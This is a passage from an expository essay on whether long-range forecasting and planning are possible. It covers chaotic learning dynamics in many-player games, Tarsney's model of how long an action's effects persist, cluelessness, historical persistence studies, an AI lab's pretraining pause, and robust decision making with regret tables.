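Nobody can write down all the payoffs in a real contest between many firms or states. For a game with ten players and ten possible actions each, the full list would contain 100 billion numbers. Researchers instead draw the payoffs at random and hold them fixed while simulated players adjust their behaviour by a learning rule. By repeating this with many games, they can see which general features make play settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) compares this aim to finding a Reynolds number, which engineers use to judge whether a fluid will flow smoothly or turbulently.

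Their players keep a score for every action. After each round, they update it:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the action would have earned on average against the others' current behaviour

Each player then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β is how strongly players favour actions with high scores. The number α is how fast players forget. If α is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts for 35% as much as a new one.

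The ratio of α to β matters most. Suppose one action keeps earning 1 more per round than another. The gap between their scores levels off at 1/α, so the odds of choosing the better action approach e^(β/α) to 1. With β at 0.05, those odds are about 1.6 to 1 if α is 0.1, but 148 to 1 if α is 0.01. Players with long memories (small α) commit almost completely to whatever has worked, so when one of them switches, the others' situation changes sharply.

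Economists have found that this kind of rule describes fairly well how people learn to play simple games in the laboratory. They have much less evidence about complicated games, and none of the studies in this section tests its results against the history of real states or firms.

### Memory and conflict

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, first tried this with two players who had 50 possible moves each. Play tended to settle when the players forgot quickly and one's gain was the other's loss. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, it usually went round in cycles or became chaotic. Sanders and colleagues extended the work to more players and found this broad pattern:

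| | Players forget quickly | Players have long memories |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs conflict | One stable outcome | Mostly chaos |
| Payoffs align | One stable outcome | Several stable outcomes |

Cycles were common near the boundaries between these regions, especially when payoffs were close to unrelated.

In one chaotic game with three players and 20 possible actions each, the chance that a player used a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰. An action that a player had practically never used could become a regular choice, even though nobody's payoffs had changed. If real rivals behaved like this, a country's long record of never doing something would be weak evidence that it never will.

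Calm periods would also mislead forecasters. Galla and Farmer found that the players' total payoffs stayed fairly steady for long stretches and then fluctuated wildly, much as prices do in financial markets. Sanders and colleagues found the same with three players. Some runs also looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. Even a forecaster watching closely might not be able to tell a game that would stay chaotic from one that would settle.

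Chaos is easier to forecast when only a few quantities drive it, because an observer can look for past moments that resemble the present and see what happened next. When many quantities drive it, close matches are so rare that no realistic amount of data would contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer often found chaos driven by many quantities, and they conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method. They also compared their settings with those that best fit laboratory experiments, and thought that real decisions may well fall in or near the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used games with few moves, so extending this conclusion to complicated games is a guess.

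### Adding players

The main result of Sanders and colleagues is that extra players make settling harder. When payoffs are unrelated and players have very many actions, there is one stable outcome only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. The threshold is 1.6 for two players and 16.5 for 101, so the larger group would have to forget ten times as fast. When there are many players, the threshold is nearly the same for conflicting payoffs. The region with one stable outcome therefore shrinks toward nothing as players are added.

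The evidence for large numbers of players comes from this calculation, which assumes infinitely many actions. Computer memory limited the simulations that checked it to 50 actions each for two players and only four each for five players. The simulations matched the calculation quite well for two players and less closely for five, as expected with so few actions.

The result also depends on how much each player affects the others. In these games a new player is as disruptive as each of the existing ones, so the total disturbance grows with the size of the group. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, studied a different case, in which everyone has two actions and plays a separate small game with everyone else. They made each small game matter less as the group grew, so that the total influence of the others, σ, stayed the same. If nobody has a built-in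 preference for either action, play in a very large group is stable when

α/β > (1 + Γ)σ/2

where Γ measures how far payoffs conflict, from −1 for complete conflict to 1 for complete agreement. The number of players doesn't appear in this formula. If each small game had kept its full weight instead, σ would have grown with the square root of the number of players, and so would the threshold, much as in the earlier study.

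A forecaster needs to know whether newcomers dilute the influence of existing actors. In a market of small sellers, they usually do. But when another country acquires nuclear weapons, the existing nuclear powers don't become less dangerous to one another.

Chan and Galla also show that play can settle without making individual choices predictable. In one game with 100 players and moderately conflicting payoffs, play settled when α/β was 0.3 and kept fluctuating when it was 0.1. But the players who settled were all choosing at random with even odds, because they forgot too quickly to learn anything useful, so a forecaster could give only the odds. Play was easier to forecast when players had strong reasons to favour one action whatever the others did. It was then more likely to settle, and most players mostly stuck to their favourite.

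### Taking turns

In those studies, all the players adjust simultaneously, in small steps. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies players who move one at a time. Each player switches to the best response to what the others are doing now, without remembering earlier rounds or thinking ahead. Play settles if it reaches a pure equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which everyone picks a single action rather than choosing at random. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, but about 63% of large random games have at least one.

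Whether players reach a pure equilibrium depends heavily on the order in which they move. If they take turns in a fixed cycle, they almost never reach one in large games. Heinrich and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that they do, which is about 0.2% for 40 players with two actions each. If a random player moves each time, play nearly always reaches a pure equilibrium when there is one. Mathematicians have proved this for large groups of players with two actions each, and in simulations it also held for players with more actions, even in groups as small as three.

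The fixed order fails because players can't leave a loop. Once they return to an earlier situation with the same person about to move, everything that followed will happen again. A random order eventually lets someone move out of turn, which may break the loop. Sanders and colleagues had expected that adding randomness to their learning rule would make settling rarer, but that randomness would affect what players learn. Here, randomness affects only who moves next, and it makes settling possible.

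Games with two players are an exception, because a random order only makes one of them wait. If each player has m actions and always switches to the best one, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m), or 18% for 100 actions. If they instead switch to any action that improves their payoff, they will very probably reach an equilibrium if one exists. Small details of how people adjust can therefore determine whether they ever stop adjusting, and a forecaster is unlikely to know such details about governments fifty years from now.

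### Many routes to each equilibrium

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) explains why a random order works so well. In the paper, a game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and players can reach every pure equilibrium from any situation that isn't one, using only best replies. Among games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties in anyone's preferences, nearly all are connected once there are many more players than actions. The share of exceptions falls exponentially as players are added.

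Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) found in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* that, when there are very many actions, about 1.3% of three-player games with a pure equilibrium are not connected. With four players, the figure drops to 0.002%. Two-player games are again the exception, since almost none are connected.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had earlier proved that if players know only their own preferences and what everyone did last time, no rule can guarantee that they will reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But Johnston and colleagues show that games in which every such rule fails are rare. In a connected game, play will eventually reach a pure equilibrium if each player makes a best reply with some fixed probability each round and otherwise repeats their previous action.

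### Which equilibrium?

Connectedness helps players settle, but it makes it harder to predict which equilibrium they will reach. If play can reach every equilibrium from almost anywhere, knowing the starting point doesn't rule any of them out. Two groups with the same payoffs, starting point and learning rule can end up in different equilibria because different people happened to move first.

Random games have one pure equilibrium on average, however large they are. With n players and k actions each, there are kⁿ possible situations. Each player's action is the best reply to the others' with probability 1/k, so each situation is an equilibrium with probability 1/kⁿ. Johnston and colleagues use an earlier result about how the numbers are spread in large games, in which the share with exactly z pure equilibria is e⁻¹/z!:

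| Pure equilibria | Share of large random games |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

About 42% of the games that have a pure equilibrium have more than one. If players were equally likely to end up in any of them, a forecaster who knew every payoff could name the right one about 77% of the time, but nobody knows every payoff in a contest between states. Coordination games can also have far more equilibria than random games. If an industry has to agree on ten technical standards, each with two workable options, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways for everyone to agree.

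People's mistakes may narrow down which equilibrium they end up in. If players occasionally choose a wrong action, a mistake can knock them out of one equilibrium, and in a connected game ordinary best replies can then take them to any other. Over the very long run, they spend most of their time in the equilibria that are hardest to leave by a single mistake. Johnston and colleagues report that Newton and Sawa recently used this to show that different ways of learning favour different kinds of equilibrium, depending on how well off the players are in each. So a forecaster who knew how people adjust and what mistakes they make could do better than guess.

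In a connected game, a planner who controlled the order of moves could lead the players from any situation that isn't already an equilibrium to whichever equilibrium the planner preferred, without forcing anyone to act against their own interests. This would take far less power than a singleton has, but the planner would have to know everyone's preferences and decide who may act at every step. The chair of a negotiation has a little of this control, but nobody has it over world politics.

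### How long settling takes

A guarantee that play will settle eventually may be worthless to someone planning for the next century. Johnston and colleagues didn't calculate how long settling takes, but they expect the time to grow exponentially under the rule in which players sometimes carry on as before. Heinrich and colleagues found that in three-player games, play reached an equilibrium more often when the order of moves was more random, but took longer to do so.

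Foster and Young's players, who picked theories about each other at random, had the same problem. Suppose 20 players have two actions each, the game has one equilibrium, and one randomly chosen player reconsiders each day. If play moves as though each day's combination of actions were drawn at random, it takes about 2²⁰ days, or 2,900 years, to reach the equilibrium.

The chaos results have a similar weakness. Sanders and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 500,000 rounds before concluding that play would not settle. Governments get far fewer chances to adjust in a century, so the long-run behaviour of a learning rule may never appear.

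### Forecasting the average

As in matching pennies, the average may be easy to forecast even when single moves are not. Suppose drivers choose between two roads. Journey times on the first are 0.4 times the share of drivers using it, and on the second 0.6 times the share using that one. The times are equal when 60% take the first road, which is the equilibrium. In a standard model that Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, build on, drivers shift toward the road that was quicker today:

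tomorrow's odds = today's odds × e^(−a(x − b))

The odds here are the number of drivers on the first road divided by the number on the second. The first road's share of drivers is x today and b at equilibrium, and a is how strongly drivers react. Traffic settles if a is at most 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8.3 in this example. If a is 20, drivers overreact, and the first road's share goes from 50% to 88%, 3%, 99.96% and then 47%.

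The average over the first four of those days is 60.2%, almost exactly the equilibrium. This happens because the first road's odds of being chosen fall after each day it is too busy and rise after each day it is too quiet. If it stayed too busy on average, its odds would fall toward zero and it would be empty. So the long-run average must be b, even when the daily figures are chaotic. Metaxas and Sapsis found that this still holds when drivers also worry about rare disasters on one road and have a fixed tendency to remember past risks.

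For a road planner, though, the average share alone would be a bad guide to how well the roads work. Over the same four days, the average journey takes about 60% longer than it would if traffic had settled, because huge queues on one road add more time than an empty road saves. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate long-run averages of quantities such as journey time even when traffic is chaotic. In some cases the long-run pattern depends on the initial traffic pattern, so a forecaster would need to know that too.

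### How far random games resemble the world

Random games give every possible arrangement of preferences the same weight, but some arrangements are more common in the world than others. Johnston and colleagues point out that potential games are extremely rare among random games, although they are a good model of things like congestion. In a potential game, every move that benefits the player who makes it also raises a single shared quantity. Players who make only such moves can't return to an earlier set of choices, because the shared quantity would have to fall. If they move one at a time, in a fixed or random order, they always settle, and they can do so quickly.

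Real payoffs also have causes, which give them patterns that random numbers lack. Neighbouring countries affect each other more than distant ones do, and most firms care about only a few competitors. Such patterns could make settling easier or harder, and results about all possible games don't show which. Random games are useful as a warning against assuming that learning must lead to equilibrium, or that it can't, but they are a poor basis for estimating how likely a particular contest is to settle.

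The other large difference is that real games change while people are learning them. Suppose 20 players have reached an equilibrium, and each has a 1% chance every year that new technology or new leaders will make them prefer another action. The equilibrium has an 82% chance of surviving one year but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 25. If the players need more than 25 years to find the next one, they will spend most of their time out of equilibrium, even though they would have settled eventually if the game had stayed the same.

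New players change the game too. Chan and Galla studied a version in which some players can sit out a round, and found the same three kinds of behaviour as before: one stable outcome, several, or none. But their model included every potential player from the start, with fixed payoffs. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and many of the newer members weren't independent states when the older ones began learning to deal with each other.

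## Whether the effects of an action last or are undone by others

New states, leaders and technology can undo a planner's achievements, just as they can upset an equilibrium. If diplomats get a weapon banned today, every later government will have a chance to bring it back. Tarsney has calculated how long an achievement would have to last to do more good than helping people now.

Tarsney's four conditions for a lasting difference are importance, tractability, persistence and complement persistence (whether the worse state would also have lasted). Tarsney thinks long-term plans most often fail on the last two. Doubts about importance or tractability also count against short-term projects, while doubts about persistence count only against long-term ones. Trivial differences can last a long time. For example, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly sure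 it will still be there in a million years, even though it will benefit nobody.

If people can't improve the far future, Tarsney thinks the reason is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone with ordinary abilities who knew the probability of every result of every action could write a book telling key people and institutions exactly what to do, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. But Tarsney imagines only one such author. If two people with opposite aims had this knowledge, each could write a book to counter the other's, and knowledge would no longer guarantee control.

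### Events that wipe out a difference

Suppose an action has made the world better, and the improvement still exists 1,000 years from now, when Tarsney's far future begins. A nullifying event is any later event after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone took the action. Some nullifying events destroy the improvement, and others would have brought it about even if nobody had taken the action.

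An action's effect can end because others undo it or because others would later have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a treaty has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and that if diplomats had failed to agree on it, later diplomats would have had a 2% chance each year of agreeing on the same terms. The treaty has an even chance of lasting 69 years, but the difference the first diplomats made has a combined 3% chance of ending each year, so it has an even chance of lasting only 23 years.

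If nullifying events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that a difference lasts another t years is

e^(−rt)

If events that would undo a difference happen once per thousand years on average (r = 0.001), the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000.

### How low the rate has to be

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics might instead help prevent human extinction. A later catastrophe that killed everyone anyway would nullify the effect of that research, and so would another intelligent species replacing humans, whether it evolved on Earth or came from elsewhere.

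To estimate how much the research would help, Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing but human survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. Five billion people would work about 10¹⁶ hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, which would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ if every hour helped equally. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic, because people would presumably do the most useful work first, but uses it to make the test hard.

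In the steady-state version of the model, people stay on Earth, and each year of civilisation is worth 6 billion years of healthy life. A difference lasts 1/r years on average, so the research is worth about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / r = 0.00012 / r

years of healthy life. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, which means that the difference would have to last 83 million years on average.

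In the cubic-growth version, people start settling other stars 1,000 years from now and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The research then does better than public health if r is below 0.000135, which means the effect lasts about 7,400 years on average. Over part of the range, the value is proportional to 1/r⁴, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. Within that part, dividing r by ten makes the research 10,000 times more valuable.

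The table shows Tarsney's results, with the value of the public health programmes set at 1.

| Yearly rate r | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Value of research if people stay on Earth | Value if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | Practically zero | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
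| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.012 | 47 million |

These thresholds depend heavily on guesses. If $1 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and a future Earth held a hundred times as much value as today's, the steady-state threshold would rise to 0.006, and the difference would have to last only about 170 years on average instead of 83 million.

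Nobody knows r, the yearly rate at which later events cancel the difference an action makes. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 0.01 for human survival but can't rule out a rate so low that it would hardly matter over trillions of years. For reforms of institutions or values, which make up most of what governments plan, Tarsney expects r to be higher, perhaps much higher, because later generations could easily reverse a reform, or adopt it themselves if nobody did so now.

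### Relying on tiny probabilities

Since nobody knows the right value of r, Tarsney asks how much probability a reasonable person must give to the favourable cases. Suppose there is at least a one in a thousand chance that people will settle other stars and, if they do, at least a one in a thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. The combined probability is only one in a million, but that is enough to make the research 47 times as valuable as public health. Adding a one in a million chance that each star could support 10²⁵ simulated lives makes it more than 100 billion times as valuable.

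Tarsney is uneasy about winning the argument this way. Nearly all of the research's advantage might come from outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. To test how fragile such a result is, Tarsney suggests ignoring each option's very best and worst outcomes and seeing how much probability one has to ignore before the ranking changes. With more optimistic inputs, one might have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more.

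People disagree enormously about such numbers. One of the paper's reviewers thought the chance of the simulated lives, or of very fast space travel, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident. Forecasting records can't settle this, since Tetlock's forecasters gave their answers in steps of ten percentage points. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds up for people who simply maximise expected value, but remains in doubt for those who distrust tiny probabilities. Even people who maximise expected value might do best to think thousands or millions of years ahead rather than billions.

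### A hundred governments

The rate r rises with the number of actors who could undo a change. Suppose any of 100 governments could undo it, and each independently has a 0.01% chance of doing so in a given year. The combined rate is about 1% a year, so the change has a half-life of ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 years. With only one such government, the half-life would be about 6,900 years. To keep the combined rate of 100 governments below 0.000135, each government's annual chance of undoing the change could be at most about 1 in 740,000.

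However, this assumes that one government is enough to undo the change. If it takes two governments acting in the same year, there are 4,950 possible pairs, each with a chance of 0.0001² a year, and the half-life rises to about 14,000 years. Much of this increase disappears if governments copy one another. If one government's defection gave each of the others a 1% chance of following that year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, and the half-life would drop to about 110 years.

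Other actors can also repair what someone has broken. Suppose a treaty has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and whenever it is not in force, governments have a 9% chance each year of agreeing on it again. Over the long run it will be in force 90% of the time. But if governments would have had the same 9% chance each year of agreeing on it without the original diplomats, the effect of those diplomats' work shrinks by 10% a year and halves about every seven years. Who signed the treaty first hardly matters in the long run, because enough people want it that others would have signed it anyway.

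A poem is different, because nobody else would have written it. If several libraries hold copies and replace any that are lost, the poem can last for a very long time, like the stored minds that Finnveden and colleagues describe. So a planner who wants to make a lasting difference needs other people who will preserve the result but would not have produced it themselves. A constitution might qualify if citizens grow attached to it after it comes into force.

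### Will everything wash out?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks no one can meet these conditions for long enough. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he argues that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available today will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. (Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.)

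One of his arguments is that small chances of failure compound. Suppose a good effect has a 99% chance of surviving each century. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the chance of surviving them all is 0.99 to the power of ten million, which has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty provides a reply to this calculation, which assumes that the forecaster knows the risk per century. If there is even a one in a million chance that the risk is practically zero, the effect has about a one in a million chance of lasting, however many centuries pass. To take an invented example over a shorter period, suppose the annual risk r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 45%, whereas using the average of the two rates would give only 0.6%. So compounding doesn't make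 the expected effect vanish, but over a billion years the reply brings back the worry about relying on tiny probabilities.

Schwitzgebel also argues that nobody knows which actions would have good effects so far ahead. He doubts that anyone can say whether even a nuclear war would be bad on that timescale, since the survivors might become careful enough to avoid something worse. A longtermist could answer that extinction would leave no survivors to learn anything. Schwitzgebel doesn't accept this, because he thinks nobody can tell whether a billion years with humans would be better than a billion years without them.

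If an action has any chance of causing infinitely many good and bad effects, their sum has no definite value, and any finite benefit makes no difference to it. But this problem would also affect someone deciding whether to treat a sick child. It is a good reason to discount or cut off very distant effects when making decisions, but it doesn't show where the cut-off should be, and it has no bearing on plans for the next few centuries.

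### Not knowing whether the effects are good

Philosophers call it cluelessness when people have no reasonable way to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. As early as 1903, G. E. Moore wrote, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that no rational person would rely on forecasts of an action's effects beyond a few centuries at most.

James Lenman gave the modern version in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary actions can have effects like this too. Delaying a stranger for a minute may change when a couple conceives, and so which child they have and who all that child's descendants are, and these differences never disappear.

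Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such effects need not stop anyone from making a decision. The woman's descendants could just as easily have included someone who prevented a war. The bandit has no evidence either way, so the possibilities cancel out when he compares his options, and he can decide based on the effects he does foresee.

But Greaves thinks some cases are harder, because people have real evidence that points in both directions. Charities that hand out mosquito nets save children's lives. This may also change population size, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. As an invented example, suppose exactly one of two such effects will happen, one doing 100 units of good and the other 100 units of harm, and reasonable people put the chance of the good one anywhere between 40% and 60%. The expected long-run effect then lies between −20 and +20,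 so it could outweigh a certain benefit of 10 from the lives saved.

One reply is that people have to choose anyway, so they should act on their best estimate. Tarsney builds this into the model by assuming that a rational person gives every relevant possibility a precise probability. That makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't help two people whose equally reasonable estimates have opposite signs.

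In some cases, the fading of effects is a better answer. If later events wipe out both the good and the harm from an action within a century or two, the lives it saves now will usually matter more than the later effects. Schwitzgebel's argument from compounding therefore weakens his argument from cluelessness, because if an action's effects almost certainly disappear, it matters much less that nobody knows whether they would have been good.

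Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 essay series, *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, extends the problem to possibilities nobody has thought of. Greaves's donor knows what might happen, but people trying to improve the whole future are unaware of many possibilities and so can't give them probabilities. The chemists who developed CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 were looking for gases that wouldn't poison people or catch fire. Nobody showed until the 1970s that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, so the chemists couldn't have listed the most important consequence. DiGiovanni argues that gaps like this leave the overall comparison between actions indeterminate, and that intuition can't fill them.

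Someone could reply, as Greaves did to Lenman, that unknown possibilities are as likely to favour one action as another. DiGiovanni would want a reason to believe this, since a lack of evidence for a bias doesn't show that there is none. Experience might sometimes provide evidence either way. After CFCs, for example, a regulator has reason to suspect any new gas that stays in the air for decades, even without knowing what harm it might do. But learning this way requires earlier surprises of the same type, and there are none on a scale of thousands of years.

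DiGiovanni's argument is aimed at people who want to weigh every effect of an action on everyone, for all time. If a government only wants a border treaty to hold for fifty years, most of the effects it is unaware of don't matter to that goal, but it still has to worry that neighbours will react in ways none of its diplomats have imagined.

### Effects that seem to have lasted for centuries

Economists have looked for long-lasting effects in historical data. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities forced villages in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell, in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), compared districts on either side of this system's boundary and estimated that it still lowered household consumption by about 25% inside the boundary. Nathan Nunn (2008) found that African countries that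 lost more people to the slave trades are poorer today.

Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), found that German towns that murdered their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, nearly 600 years later. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, as one would expect if more contact with outsiders makes old differences disappear faster.

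The economic historian Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind may be statistical accidents. Places near each other tend to be alike in climate, wealth and much else, so a hundred towns don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Kelly re-examined more than two dozen persistence studies from leading journals, replacing the historical variable with random numbers that were similar for neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

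Suppose, for example, that 100 towns fall into ten regions, and all the towns in a region are identical. A researcher who treats them as 100 separate cases might find an effect four standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries. But there are only ten separate cases, so the standard error should be about three times larger. The effect is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance more than one time in five.

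Kelly's criticism matters most for studies that compare places scattered across a continent or the world. It applies less to Dell's comparison because districts on either side of a boundary share much of their geography, though neighbouring districts also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the mines. Some effects have probably lasted for centuries, but the published studies seem to exaggerate how common and how certain this is.

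Even the best of these studies give a planner only weak evidence about r, just as 25 years without nuclear war are weak evidence about the yearly risk of one. An effect had an 83% chance of surviving from 1812 to 2000 if r was 0.001 and a 98% chance if r was 0.0001, so its survival does little to show which rate is right. Researchers also tend to study events that they suspect still matter, and leave out the many reforms that left no trace. Nobody in these cases was trying to produce the result that lasted. The Spanish officials wanted silver and had no idea how well Peruvian households would be living two centuries after they left.

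### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by one company may show how quickly an action's effects can disappear. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He added that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

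Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's median estimate of how much a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. It was only two to three days, though he thought the group's model underestimated the slowdown slightly. Most of the other 39 or 40 days are probably recovered because the estimate is for a company that delays a training run "while not stopping R&D", not because rivals cancel them out. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use them when pretraining starts. If research ran about 6% slower for six weeks and everything else caught up afterwards, the loss would be about two and a half days.

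Lifland didn't say how much each cause contributes, but other evidence supports this explanation. Companies can improve a model a great deal after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a different measure in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a cap on how well models may do in pretraining. They warn that companies would keep discovering better methods under the cap and could catch up very quickly if someone lifted it.

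Restrictions that slow research itself have larger effects in the same group's model. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. According to the paper, the delays are no longer than this because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These waits apply to one model after another, so they aren't directly comparable with a single six-week delay, but they show that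 the kind of work a company pauses can matter more than the length of the pause.

Rivals would matter more if Anthropic stopped everything. Suppose it were 30 days ahead of its closest competitor and halted all work for six weeks. The competitor would reach the dangerous capability first, 30 days later than Anthropic would have, and a longer halt would not delay it further. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

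Other companies might also copy the restraint instead of taking advantage of it, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and copying a practice that attracts staff is easier for a rival than delaying its own models. But if even one close competitor matched a delay, the effect could be larger than anything Anthropic could achieve alone. Larsen and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

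## Whether one can plan well without a long-range forecast

Companies that agree on a common limit for AI can plan without predicting when AI will reach it, as long as they notice when it does and have already decided how to respond. Many long-range plans can work this way, so planners may need much less foresight than critics of forecasting suppose. How much they still need depends mainly on how long their next step takes and who else has to agree to it.

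### Testing plans against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out a method called robust decision making. (This is Steven Popper, not the philosopher Karl.) Writing for RAND, an American policy research organisation, they stopped asking what the future would bring and asked which actions today would turn out acceptably in most of the futures they could imagine. They designed the method for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are or which outcomes are good. It has roughly six steps:

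1. List the possible plans, the things nobody knows, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. Use a computer model to work out how each plan would turn out in hundreds to millions of different futures.
3. Pick a plan that does reasonably well in most of them, by everyone's standards.
4. Have the computer search for futures in which this plan fails badly.
5. Redesign the plan to cope with those failures, and test it again.
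6. When time or ideas run out, describe the failures that remain and let the decision-makers judge whether to risk them.

The model has to produce test cases varied enough that one of them is close to what actually happens, but it doesn't have to make correct predictions.

Lempert and colleagues measure failure by regret, which compares a plan with the best one available for the same future:

regret of a plan in a future = result of the best plan in that future − result of this plan

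### The sea wall again

The engineer who had to choose a single height for a sea wall could instead build a low wall on foundations strong enough for it to be raised later. The table gives invented costs for a town, in millions of pounds, including flood damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Sea rises slowly | Moderately | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 (0) | 300 (20) | 900 (500) | 500 |
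| High wall | 400 (300) | 400 (120) | 400 (0) | 300 |
| Low wall that can be raised | 150 (50) | 280 (0) | 500 (100) | 100 |

If a slow rise is most likely, a town that plans for the most likely future will build the low wall, and may end up £500 million worse off than with the best choice. A town that wants to minimise its largest possible regret will build the wall that can be raised. That wall is the cheapest in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it costs at most £100 million more than the cheapest.

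The town could instead assign probabilities to the futures and choose the option with the lowest average cost. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the raisable wall has the lowest average, 224 against 240. With 70%, 25% and 5%, the low wall does, 190 against 200. Two engineers could easily disagree by that much, and the town would have no way to tell which was right.

Judging plans by their largest regret has problems, several of which Lempert and colleagues take from Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the rule. One extreme and very unlikely future can decide the result, and a view held by one person counts for as much as a view held by thousands. So they look for plans with small regrets across a wide range of futures, then examine the cases where those plans fail, rather than apply the rule mechanically.

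### Sixteen plans that failed

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century, using a simple model with a rich North and a poor South. They began with 16 fixed plans. Each plan added 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points to the yearly rate at which pollution per unit of output fell in each region.

The plan that added one point in both regions did well in three scenarios based on the work of the Global Scenarios Group, a team of environmental researchers. A committee that looked only at those three would probably have adopted it. But it failed in many futures where the economy grew faster than technology got cleaner. Each of the 16 plans failed in a wide range of futures by at least one of the study's four standards of human welfare. The modest plans did too little when the problem was serious, and the drastic ones wasted money when the problem would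 have gone away without them.

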